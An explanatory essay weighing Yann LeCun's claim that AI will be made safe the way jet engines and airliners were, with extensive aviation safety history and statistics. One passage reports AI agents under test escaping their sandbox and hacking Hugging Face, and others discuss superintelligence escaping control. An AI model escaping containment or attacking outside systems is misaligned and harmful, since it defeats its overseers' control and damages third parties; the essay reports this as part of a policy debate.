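# Will AI Be Made Safe the Way Aircraft Were? The Aviation Analogy Examined

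## What is the aviation analogy, and who makes it?

The aviation analogy is the argument that engineers will make advanced AI safe much as earlier engineers made airliners safe, by building a design that works, trying it on a small scale, finding out what fails, fixing it, and repeating the process for as many years as it takes.

The analogy's best-known advocate is the French computer scientist Yann LeCun. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI. LeCun was for years chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. He now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded, and teaches at New York University. He is the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned about the dangers of AI, Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun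 has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

### Some terms

A turbojet is a jet engine that draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and pushes the aircraft forward by throwing the hot gas out of the back. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. Modern airliners use a descendant, the turbofan, but LeCun calls both "turbojets". The example attracts him because such an engine runs extremely hot for many hours at a stretch and could fail in hundreds of ways, yet passengers rarely experience a failure.

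A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most are large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text by predicting the next word. Developers train such a model rather than programming its behaviour line by line, then test it to find out what it can do. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It runs code or opens websites, then uses the result to choose the next step.

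Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend, rather than goals that training happened to produce. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match humans in every domain, including science. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about how such machines will arrive and whether people will have time to make them safe.

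### The analogy from 1890 to Seoul

LeCun has compared AI to aviation as it stood in at least four different years, and the purpose of the comparison changes with the year he chooses.

The earliest date comes from LeCun's Twitter posts in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Thousands of people, including Bengio, had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models. LeCun wrote that many discussions of AI safety seemed "as speculative as discussions about airliner safety in 1890", which is thirteen years before the Wright brothers flew. He thought it was premature to argue about the risks of human-level AI until somebody had a basic design and a demonstration of a system that could credibly reach that level. In a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark that spring, he changed the date to 1920 and the airliner to a turbojet. He added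 that without a semi-credible design, people were "discussing the sex of angels", an old phrase for a theological dispute that nobody can settle.

In June 2023 he made much the same comparison to the BBC, in remarks carried by Electronic Specifier's *AI won't destroy jobs forever, says Meta scientist*. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He thought people feared AI because they could not picture how engineers would make it safe, and added that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". In a May 2024 post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), he again made the point about timing, saying the field needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat" before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people.

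The point of all these versions is that it is too early to ask. LeCun made a different point in *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview with TIME. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who has long warned that the first superintelligence could escape control as soon as someone switches it on. LeCun compared this scenario to a plan in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet and, without testing it, "put a thousand people in it, fly it across the Atlantic" and hope. He said that nobody would do anything so stupid, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning (during which, according to an editor's note, thousands of passengers died). He also used the analogy to argue about who is entitled to an opinion, saying that almost anyone can imagine a turbojet blowing up, but designing a reliable one takes rare expertise.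 In this version the jet already exists, at least on paper, and the comparison is about how careful people behave once they have one.

LeCun had described that behaviour step by step in another of his 2023 posts. He wrote that developers of any new technology make a prototype, try it at small scale, release it to a limited extent, fix the problems, make it safer and then deploy it more widely. Governments introduce regulation and safety standards at that last stage. When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, he objected that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets either. He said that making things reliable always took "continuous & iterative refinement".

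Yann LeCun made the argument at greatest length in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He called turbojet design an analogy he had "used many times". He said that decades of adjustments to turbojet designs, rather than any general principle of turbojet safety, made it possible to cross half the world on two engines. He also said that engine makers such as General Electric don't have a separate group for turbojet safety, "because a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He expected AI to develop the same way. Developers would start with systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot and work upwards, adding guardrails (built-in limits on what a system may do) and correcting any that turned out wrong.

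By 2025 LeCun was using aviation to estimate the risk from AI. At the AI for Good summit that July, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner you board is to blow up. He meant future systems built to his own design, which would pursue set objectives within guardrails, and he acknowledged that choosing those objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem".

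The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, interrupted LeCun to suggest that the two cases were quite different, since aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world and AI has almost no regulation. LeCun disagreed, saying that AI systems that read medical images or help drive cars already have to pass careful testing and get approval from a government agency. He said chatbots avoid such rules because they can do only a little harm, and that little harm had come from them in two years of wide use.

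### The dispute over a ban

In 2026 the analogy became part of an argument about treaties. On 24 June the online magazine *Persuasion* published an essay by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence, because there is no technical method in sight for keeping people in control of machines far more capable than they are. He thinks a ban would be enforceable for now, since the most advanced chips come almost exclusively from one Taiwanese manufacturer and satellites can spot the data centres. Better algorithms and smaller hardware may make a ban unenforceable in a few years.

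Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist and *Persuasion* columnist, shared the essay on X, and LeCun replied to him with the case against such a ban. The treaty proposal itself was Miotti's. That same week, *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) quoted LeCun as saying, more bluntly, that anyone who blocks an AI because they believe it is dangerous is living in medieval obscurantism.

Like Miotti, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute want a halt, and they had drafted terms for one the year before. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states stop dangerous advances in AI capability until development can proceed without risking catastrophe, including human extinction. They think building superintelligence now would be premature, a word LeCun uses in his posts to describe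 worrying about it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. That autumn, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents had done what OpenAI asked of them and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such failures "totally preventable", which makes them the sort of fault that engineers find and repair.

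LeCun argued for that position in Seoul on 12 October 2026, at a discussion of industrial AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently voiced fears about losing control of AI, and there was talk of slowing its development. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese news report, LeCun said the recent security incidents had mainly exposed defects in existing safeguards, which better system architecture and safety engineering could fix. The aviation comparison appears in a Korean report, 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), which quotes him as saying that, with proper safety standards in place, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and rule over humanity. The jet comparison goes a little further than his earlier versions, in which AI was to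 become as safe as a jet. It also makes safety standards a condition, whereas in 2023 he had placed them at the end of the process.

### Who else argues this way

LeCun uses the turbojet example, but others reason along similar lines. The closest recent case is Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford and answered Miotti in July 2026. His essay in Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Kaplan groups AI with railroads, cars, aviation, nuclear energy and other technologies that societies learned to live with under regulation. He argues that no test separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, so a ban on superintelligence would have to stop all advanced research. He differs from LeCun on timing, though. Kaplan wants it to be a priority now for independent experts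 to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a related but looser argument that people overestimated the danger of many technologies that turned out safe, so they are probably overestimating the danger of AI. His argument leaves out the engineering, which is the part of LeCun's version that gives a reason to expect AI to turn out well.

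### The argument in five steps

LeCun has never laid his case out formally. Put together from the posts and interviews, it runs like this:

1. Nobody yet has a working design for the kind of AI that could be dangerous on a grand scale.
2. Safety engineering needs a design to work on.
3. Once a design exists, developers will try it at small scale and repair what goes wrong before they use it widely.
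4. The failures along the way will be visible, and people will survive them.
5. So AI can become as safe as flying, and bans now are premature.

Premise 1 rests on LeCun's low opinion of large language models as a route to human-level intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* he says that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", while much of the industry believes it already has the right method and only needs to scale it up. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul, again faulted language models for not reliably understanding physical laws or predicting the consequences of actions. He can therefore accept that frontier models are improving quickly without concluding that the dangerous design already exists.

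The 1890, 1920 and 1930 versions are about Premise 2. An engineer in 1930 who wanted to make jet travel safe had no turbine blades to inspect or failure records to study, and could not have worked out which alloy to use by worrying about safety in general.

The untested transatlantic jet belongs to premise 3, which contains two predictions. The technical prediction is that small trials will reveal the faults that matter. The other, about how people will act, is that someone will choose to run the trials and hold the system back if they go badly. LeCun more or less takes this second prediction for granted. In his reply to Tegmark, he wrote that, at worst, engineers would find no good way to make such systems safe, and then nobody would deploy them.

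LeCun gives several reasons for premise 4. He argues that superintelligence will not arrive as a single event, so early mistakes will happen in weak systems. Many groups will be building AI, so if one system goes rogue, others that work properly can act against it, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI", as he put it to Fridman. He also thinks AI will not want to take over, because the urge to dominate belongs to social species such as baboons and wolves, and engineers would have to build it in deliberately. He told Tegmark that getting AI slightly wrong might harm some people, "as cars and airplanes have", without wiping out humanity.

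The conclusion makes two claims, that AI will eventually be safe and that it should not be banned now, and a person can accept one without the other. Someone could believe that AI will be as safe as flying in fifty years and still want a treaty to cover the next ten. The case against a ban rests mostly on premises 1 and 2, that there is nothing yet to prohibit and nothing yet to make safe. The forecast of eventual safety rests on premises 3 and 4. If the dangerous design already existed, the first two premises would give no reason to wait, and the conclusion would depend entirely on whether the trials and repairs work as LeCun expects.

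### A weak claim and a strong one

"AI will become safe the way aircraft did" can mean two things. The weak claim is that repeated refinement will be part of making AI safe. The strong claim is that refinement will be enough without a ban, a special safety programme or a theory worked out in advance.

LeCun has made both claims. In 2023 he wrote that alignment would be manageable and less difficult than many people said, which commits him to little beyond the weak claim. He made the strong claim to Fridman, when he raised the question of whether AI needs specific provisions for safety and answered no: "you need to make better AI systems, and they will be safe". On that view, safety results from ordinary product development, as he thinks it did at the engine makers.

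Critics often grant the weak claim. Someone who expects disaster from superintelligence can still support staged releases, outside testing and public reports of every incident, and can agree that today's chatbots behave better because developers found and fixed faults. Such a critic doubts that the method will keep working when the system is more capable than its testers, or when the first serious failure leaves nobody able to make repairs. A list of faults that developers have already fixed does not settle that disagreement, because both sides expected those fixes.

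## How were jet engines and airliners made safe?

LeCun describes the turbojet's history as decades of small adjustments with no general theory of safety behind them. This description fits the first engines well but airliners less well, because much of what made flying safe happened outside the engine companies, and some of the most important lessons came from crashes.

### The first engines, 1937 to 1941

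Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force pilot, patented a turbojet in 1930. Britain's Air Ministry turned the idea down on the advice of A. A. Griffith, who had a rival gas turbine. In 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse because the ministry would not pay the £5 renewal fee. He found private money the next year and ran his first engine on 12 April 1937.

*The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* (Meher-Homji, 2000) describes those first runs. Several times the turbine shrieked and sped up to 8,000 revolutions a minute with the fuel valve closed. Patches of the combustion chamber glowed red and flames came out of the jet pipe. The engineers eventually traced this to their own fuel pump tests before starting, which let fuel collect at the bottom of the chamber and later catch fire.

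In Germany the physicist Hans von Ohain, working for the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, avoided the problem of burning liquid fuel by running his first engine on hydrogen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) dates that run to March 1937, but the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* puts it in September, so it is unclear whether he or Whittle ran an engine first. Von Ohain's engine was the first to fly, in the Heinkel He 178 on 27 August 1939. The flight had been delayed for repairs after the engine sucked in a bird during taxiing.

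Whittle could not afford to test parts separately, so he ran whole engines and looked at what broke. His second version failed after about four hours. The third had ten small combustion chambers instead of one large one, so his team could finally test a single chamber on a rig. In January 1939 alone they tried ten devices for vaporising the fuel and made nine changes to the flame tubes, but the fuel still burned badly. Isaac Lubbock of Shell provided the solution in the autumn of 1940, a burner that sprayed the fuel as a fine mist. On 15 May 1941, a Whittle engine flew for 17 minutes.

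The learning loop was quickest in these engine tests. A trial took hours or days, the damage was easy to see, and only the people in the workshop were at risk. Whittle was often among them, because he stayed beside the engine during runs that could have ended in an explosion.

### What broke, and what cured it

The turbine blades gave the most trouble. They sit in the hot gas from the combustion chamber and spin so fast that each one pulls outwards on its root with enormous force. Under this heat and force the metal creeps, meaning that it slowly stretches, even well below its melting point. A blade that creeps far enough rubs against the casing, or cracks and breaks off.

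Better metal was the main remedy. Whittle's early blades were steel. When the blades in a later engine, the W.2B, kept failing, General Electric sent sets made from a nickel alloy, and a British nickel alloy called Nimonic 80 soon followed. Engineers later cast blades with hollow passages that let cooler air flow through them and out over the surface. They also learned to grow a whole blade as a single crystal, which removes the boundaries between metal grains where much of the damage from creep occurs. In today's engines, the gas that turns the blades is hotter than their melting point.

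Whittle also changed how the turbine blades joined the disc. After one of his discs failed in February 1941, having run for 168 hours, he switched to a blade root shaped like a fir tree, whose ridges spread the load over several surfaces. He also used better blade materials.

Vibration was harder to diagnose. Meher-Homji recounts that one engine howled at 14,000 revolutions a minute, and that even a short run at that speed cracked the impeller, the spinning wheel that compresses the air. The engineers had to develop methods for predicting the speeds at which a part would resonate, so that they could avoid running the engine at those speeds. On another engine, the turbine blades began to crack at the root, in the middle or at the tip, a pattern that ordinary metal fatigue didn't explain. Whittle suspected that a temperature probe about three feet behind the turbine was disturbing the gas flow,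 and when he removed it, the cracking stopped.

Compressor surge is a breakdown in the airflow through a jet engine's compressor, which pushes air from low pressure to high. If the flow falters, the compressed air can burst back towards the front with a bang. The engine loses thrust and may be damaged. The first W.2B engines surged whenever they produced more than 1,000 pounds of thrust. By December 1941 the car maker Rover, which had taken over production, had fitted a new turbine with fewer, broader blades and a new diffuser, the part that slows the air as it leaves the impeller. That engine reached 1,510 pounds without surging. Later designers added valves that release excess air and vanes that change their angle with engine speed.

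Some blades will break off however good the metal is, so engine makers surround the fan with a casing strong enough to catch one. No practical casing can hold a heavy disc that bursts at full speed, so makers rely on inspecting discs and giving them a fixed life, after which an airline must scrap the disc even if it looks perfect.

Germany mass-produced the Junkers Jumo 004 turbojet during the Second World War even though it was far from safe. It powered the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, and Junkers had built more than 5,000 of the engines by May 1945, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet*. Germany was short of the metals needed for heat-resistant alloys, and the cooling Junkers devised to compensate was not enough. The Future of Things' *Jet Engine Development in Germany* reports that production engines lasted 25 hours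 on average, mainly because the exhaust gas damaged the turbine blades.

By comparison, before US regulators approve a twin-engine airliner's design for routes more than three hours from the nearest suitable airport, they expect its engines to shut down in flight no more than about once per 100,000 engine hours across the world fleet. That is about once in eleven years of continuous running, and good modern engines shut down several times less often. The Jumo figure is the time until the engine wore out, while the modern figure is the time between unplanned shutdowns, after which mechanics usually repair the engine and return it to service. The two are therefore not directly comparable, but they differ by a factor of thousands.

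### Bird strikes, lost blades and 150 hours at the limit

Before a new engine carries passengers, its maker must now show a regulator that the design can cope with known types of failure. This is part of type certification, a regulator's approval of an aircraft or engine design. Three of the tests under US rules are well known, and European rules are similar.

In the bird test, engineers fire dead birds into an engine running at take-off power. One version uses a single heavy bird, weighing about 3.65 kilograms for the largest engines. The engine may stop afterwards, but it must not catch fire or throw wreckage through its casing. Another version uses a volley of smaller birds to simulate a flock. In that case the engine must keep at least three-quarters of its thrust and run for another 20 minutes, long enough for a crew to return and land.

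The limits of the bird test became clear in January 2009, when a US Airways A320 hit a flock of Canada geese over New York. The birds weighed roughly twice as much as the heaviest bird the plane's engines had to withstand, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, did not add a test for birds that enter an engine's core during a climb until 2023, 14 years later.

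In the blade-release test, engineers run the engine at full speed and set off a small explosive charge at the root of a fan blade. The test usually wrecks a very expensive engine, but it shows that the casing will catch the blade, that no fire will start and that the engine will stay on its mountings as it shakes and slows to a stop. In April 2018 a fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737, and parts of the engine's outer covering tore away. One piece broke a cabin window, and a passenger died. The engine design had passed its blade-release test years before, but the test had not revealed how badly a blade striking one part of the casing could damage the outer covering.

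The endurance test lasts 150 hours, in 25 blocks of six hours, with long periods at the highest speeds and temperatures the maker wants approved. Engineers then take the engine apart and measure the wear. The test gives good evidence that the design can run at its limits, but it can't show how an engine will age over tens of thousands of hours of ordinary flying. Airlines and makers learn that from service experience, the record of a design in use. For engines meant for long ocean routes from their first day in service, US regulators can ask for another test of 3,000 simulated flights.

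All three tests deal with dangers engineers already knew about, mostly because something had gone wrong before. The first jet airliner failed in a way its makers believed they had ruled out.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet began carrying passengers between London and Johannesburg in May 1952. It flew at up to 40,000 feet, about twice as high as its propeller-driven rivals, so its cabin had to withstand a much greater pressure difference with the outside air. On every flight the cabin swelled slightly as the plane climbed and shrank back as it descended.

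On 10 January 1954 a Comet of the British airline BOAC broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying its Comets. Most of the wreckage was on the seabed and nobody knew the cause. A committee listed possible causes, with fire high on the list, and de Havilland made dozens of changes to address them. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet, on charter to South African Airways, broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

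The British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness and gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, under Arnold Hall. The Royal Navy brought up most of the Elba aircraft, and Hall's staff pieced it together on a frame. They also built a water tank around the fuselage of a third Comet, with the wings sticking out through the sides. By pumping water in and out of the cabin, they could imitate the pressure changes of a whole flight in a few minutes, while hydraulic jacks bent the wings. They used water because it barely compresses, so a failing cabin would split and leave the crack for them to examine. Compressed air would have blown the cabin apart and destroyed the evidence.

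The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including about 1,200 real flights made before the test. The crack had started at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall, where the stress was much higher than de Havilland had calculated. The cause was metal fatigue, the slow growth of a crack under a load that is harmless once but is repeated thousands of times. Hall's team then found signs of fatigue at the corner of a roof opening in the Elba wreckage. That aircraft had made about 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made about 900.

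De Havilland had tested a section of Comet cabin for fatigue. It lasted some 18,000 pressure cycles before it broke, which seemed enough for many years of safe flying. But engineers had already used the same section for a strength test, raising the pressure to as much as twice the working level. That had stretched the metal very slightly at the most heavily stressed corners. When they let the pressure down, the surrounding metal squeezed those corners, which held back cracks in all the later cycles. Nobody at de Havilland realised that this had made the test section much more resistant to fatigue than the Comets that airlines flew, which had never been strengthened in this way.

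De Havilland redesigned the cabin, and in October 1958 the new Comet 4 made the first transatlantic jet flights with paying passengers. Aircraft makers learned to use separate test pieces for strength and fatigue, and to design structures in which a crack would stop growing or become detectable before it was fatal. The case supports LeCun in that engineers found the fault and fixed it for good. But the people who died near Naples were flying on an aircraft that had just undergone a round of repairs based on guesses. The process of finding and fixing faults began to work only when Hall's team could reproduce the failure.

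### Regulators, investigators and reports

The US government began regulating aviation safety before the first jet engine ran, whereas LeCun's account of how developers introduce new technology puts government safety standards at the last stage, when use is spreading. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, eleven years before Whittle first ran his engine, and made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots, approving aircraft and investigating accidents. Much of the young industry had lobbied for the law because customers were afraid to fly. By 1930, when LeCun imagines someone asking too early about turbojet safety, the system that would later approve jets already existed, though it had no rules for jet engines yet.

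The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set up an Air Safety Board, as Higgins writes in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*. Congress created what is now the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, dates from 1967 and became fully independent of the transport department in 1975. Separating investigation from regulation matters because an accident may be partly the regulator's fault. The NTSB cannot make rules, but it publishes what it thinks happened and recommends changes, which the FAA must respond to.

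An investigation now under way illustrates the process. In November 2025 the left engine of a UPS cargo aircraft, an MD-11, came off the wing during take-off from Louisville, and 14 people died, most of them on the ground. The NTSB (2026) held a two-day public hearing the following May and said at its close that staff would next analyse the evidence and draft a report, with a probable cause and safety recommendations, for the board to consider at another public meeting. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, such investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

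Investigators need evidence that survives the crash. Work on the Comet losses prompted David Warren, an Australian fuel chemist, to propose a recorder that would preserve the last minutes of cockpit sound. US authorities required flight data recorders on high-flying airliners from 1958 and cockpit voice recorders in the 1960s. Airlines now also study data from routine flights to find problems, such as a runway that crews often approach too fast.

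Confidential reporting began after one airline's warning failed to reach another. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain outside Washington, killing 92 people, because its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake but avoided a crash. United told its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such incidents to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names, and a person who reports an honest mistake gets some protection from penalties. In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which pools safety data. Higgins writes that its members agreed early on not to compete over safety.

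States don't always do what these arrangements require. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) (2026), the airlines' trade body, found that states had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. In Africa the figure was 19%, and Africa also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025. Poor reporting probably doesn't fully explain that rate, since 71% of the African accidents involved turboprops, whose accident rate worldwide that year was about four times that of jets.

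### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark on autopilot, at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air, when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot recovered within about five seconds, and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet. But the drop threw people against the ceiling, and 22 suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

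*The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) describes how investigators worked through the possible causes. Flight recorder data ruled out turbulence, because the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down, had moved at the moment the plane fell. The pilots had not touched the controls, and the sensors showed no defect. The command had come from one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers. Their manufacturer, Thales, examined both with NTSB staff present and found no physical damage. The remaining explanation was a bit flip, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

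On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data essential to the flight controls. The European and US regulators issued emergency orders the same day. The alert covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320 family then flying. Most needed a fix that took a few hours at most, but some older jets needed different hardware, ch-aviation reported in *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). By 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

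The trigger is still an inference, because a particle leaves no trace and the NTSB has not finished its inquiry. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar-monitoring centre, notes that no solar particle storm was in progress that day, which makes a cosmic ray from deep space a more likely cause than the sun.

Particles of this kind strike aircraft all the time, so a strike alone does not explain the failure. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that the computers were running a recent software release, L104, and that the fix was to return to its predecessor, L103+. Daniels, who has written flight software for Airbus aircraft, suspects that L104 added a function that no other computer cross-checked and that kept too few spare copies of critical data. Airbus has not published enough to confirm this. If he is right, a change meant to improve the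 software introduced the fault. Airlines could remove it over a weekend because they still had an earlier version with a good record.

The industry has not always acted so quickly. In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and Boeing started work on new software, but the aircraft kept flying. Less than five months later the same system brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the fleet only after that crash. As with the Comet, the second crash happened before the underlying problem had been fixed.

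### How far the risk has fallen

Arnold Barnett of MIT measures safety as the probability that a passenger will die on a flight chosen at random. His results, reported by MIT News in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Passenger deaths per 10 million boardings, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 28.6 |
| 1978–1987 | 13.3 |
| 1988–1997 | 7.7 |
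| 1998–2007 | 3.7 |
| 2008–2017 | 1.27 |
| 2018–2022 | 0.73 |

The risk has fallen 39-fold, to one death for every 13.7 million boardings, a drop of about 7% a year. Barnett had expected further gains to get harder, but the risk has kept falling. In the countries with the weakest safety records, a passenger was still 36.5 times as likely to die as in the countries with the strongest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so most of that difference presumably comes from training, maintenance, airports and regulation.

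Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares fatal accident rates across four generations of jet, using ten-year averages. Early jets such as the Comet and the Boeing 707 had 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights around 1981, when Airbus' figures for them end. Second-generation jets, which had better autopilots, had a rate of 1.11 when their figures end in the 2000s. The third generation, which introduced electronic displays, now has a rate of 0.14, and the fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, has a rate of 0.04. Airbus has an interest in this result, since its own jets make 79% of fourth-generation flights. The older figures also reflect the airports and air traffic control of their day as well as the aircraft, but third- and fourth-generation jets both fly today, and the newer generation's rate is less than a third of the older one's.

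Airbus's reasons for the fall in accidents fit poorly with LeCun's remark that a better turbojet is also a safer one. From the second generation of airliners to the third, the rate of crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87%. Navigation displays and terrain warnings accounted for much of the drop. From the third generation to the fourth, accidents from loss of control fell by 91%, which Airbus credits to computers that stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond its limits. In many of the earlier crashes, the engines were running normally. Equipment added mainly for safety, along with better training and regulation, prevented later ones.

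Safety does not improve every year. IATA, which also counts turboprops, recorded 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 the year before, mostly because 241 people died on board an Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June. The five-year average still improved, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

The editor's note in TIME about thousands of passenger deaths was an understatement. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents between 1959 and 2025, which killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 on the ground or in other aircraft. The count leaves out Soviet-built jets, hijackings and sabotage, and the Air India crash, whose cause was still undetermined when Boeing published the report. It also starts too late to include the Comet crashes of 1954. Higgins puts the total for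 all civil aviation since the Wright brothers at about 185,000 deaths.

Many of those deaths were not necessary for learning how to make jets safer, because they happened in accidents of a kind that investigators already understood, on aircraft without a warning system that others carried, or with crews who had not had the training. But airlines sold tickets throughout, without waiting for jets to become as safe as they are now. In the ten years to 2025, by far the safest decade in Boeing's record, another 1,115 people died on board.

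## Why did refinement work in aviation, and does it work everywhere?

At an expert forum on nuclear energy and climate change, a manager involved in Chinese infrastructure applied a version of LeCun's argument to nuclear reactors. He accepted that the public was worried, but he thought the engineering and management practices that made air travel safe would work for nuclear power too, and that people would see this in time. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, recounts the exchange in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) to dispute the manager's argument. He agrees that aviation's methods work, but he thinks they work for reasons other than the official ones, and that those reasons make the methods hard to copy.

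### A billion hours

Before an airliner design may carry passengers, regulators want evidence that no single kind of system failure will bring the aircraft down more than about once in a billion flight hours. When they set this limit, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed new designs one serious accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed, rather arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each one a hundredth of that allowance.

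No test can demonstrate a rate that low. One system would have to run for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, and even a run of that length without a failure would not be enough. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so zero failures in n hours supports only the claim that the rate is below about 3/n.

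By this rule, a billion hours without a failure would support a rate of three failures per billion hours. To support a rate of one per billion, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still take about 342 years.

The history of jet travel is too short as well. Commercial jets have flown 1.969 billion hours since 1959, according to Boeing, whose count excludes Soviet and Chinese designs. If one part had been on every flight and had never failed, the record would support a failure rate no lower than about 1.5 per billion hours. Service records can check the overall allowance of one disaster in ten million hours, since that takes only 30 million hours without a disaster. But a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about eight years to accumulate those hours, and regulators have to decide before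 the aircraft carries passengers.

### Two engines and a flock of birds

Engineers get around the problem with redundancy, which means fitting backup parts so that one can fail without endangering the aircraft. Redundancy also helps a manufacturer win approval, because it can calculate failure rates that are too low to test directly. Suppose two parts each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both parts fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. The manufacturer only has to test each part to one in ten thousand.

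Multiplying the probabilities underestimates the risk if the parts can fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that 1% of each part's failures come from something that also disables the other part. The chance of losing both is then about 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, which is a hundred times worse than before. Adding a third part barely helps if the shared cause disables it too. The chance of losing all three stays at about one in a million, whereas it would be one in a trillion if the failures were fully independent.

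So the answer depends almost entirely on the 1%, which a laboratory can't measure directly because of the same shortage of time. Engineers have to estimate it by thinking of everything the parts might have in common. Birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely, which is how the A320 over New York lost thrust in both. At Fukushima in 2011, the safety case treated the backup generators as more independent than they were. Most stood in basements, and the tsunami flooded them together. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), Downer argues that such ambiguities make regulators' predictions about redundancy imperfect.

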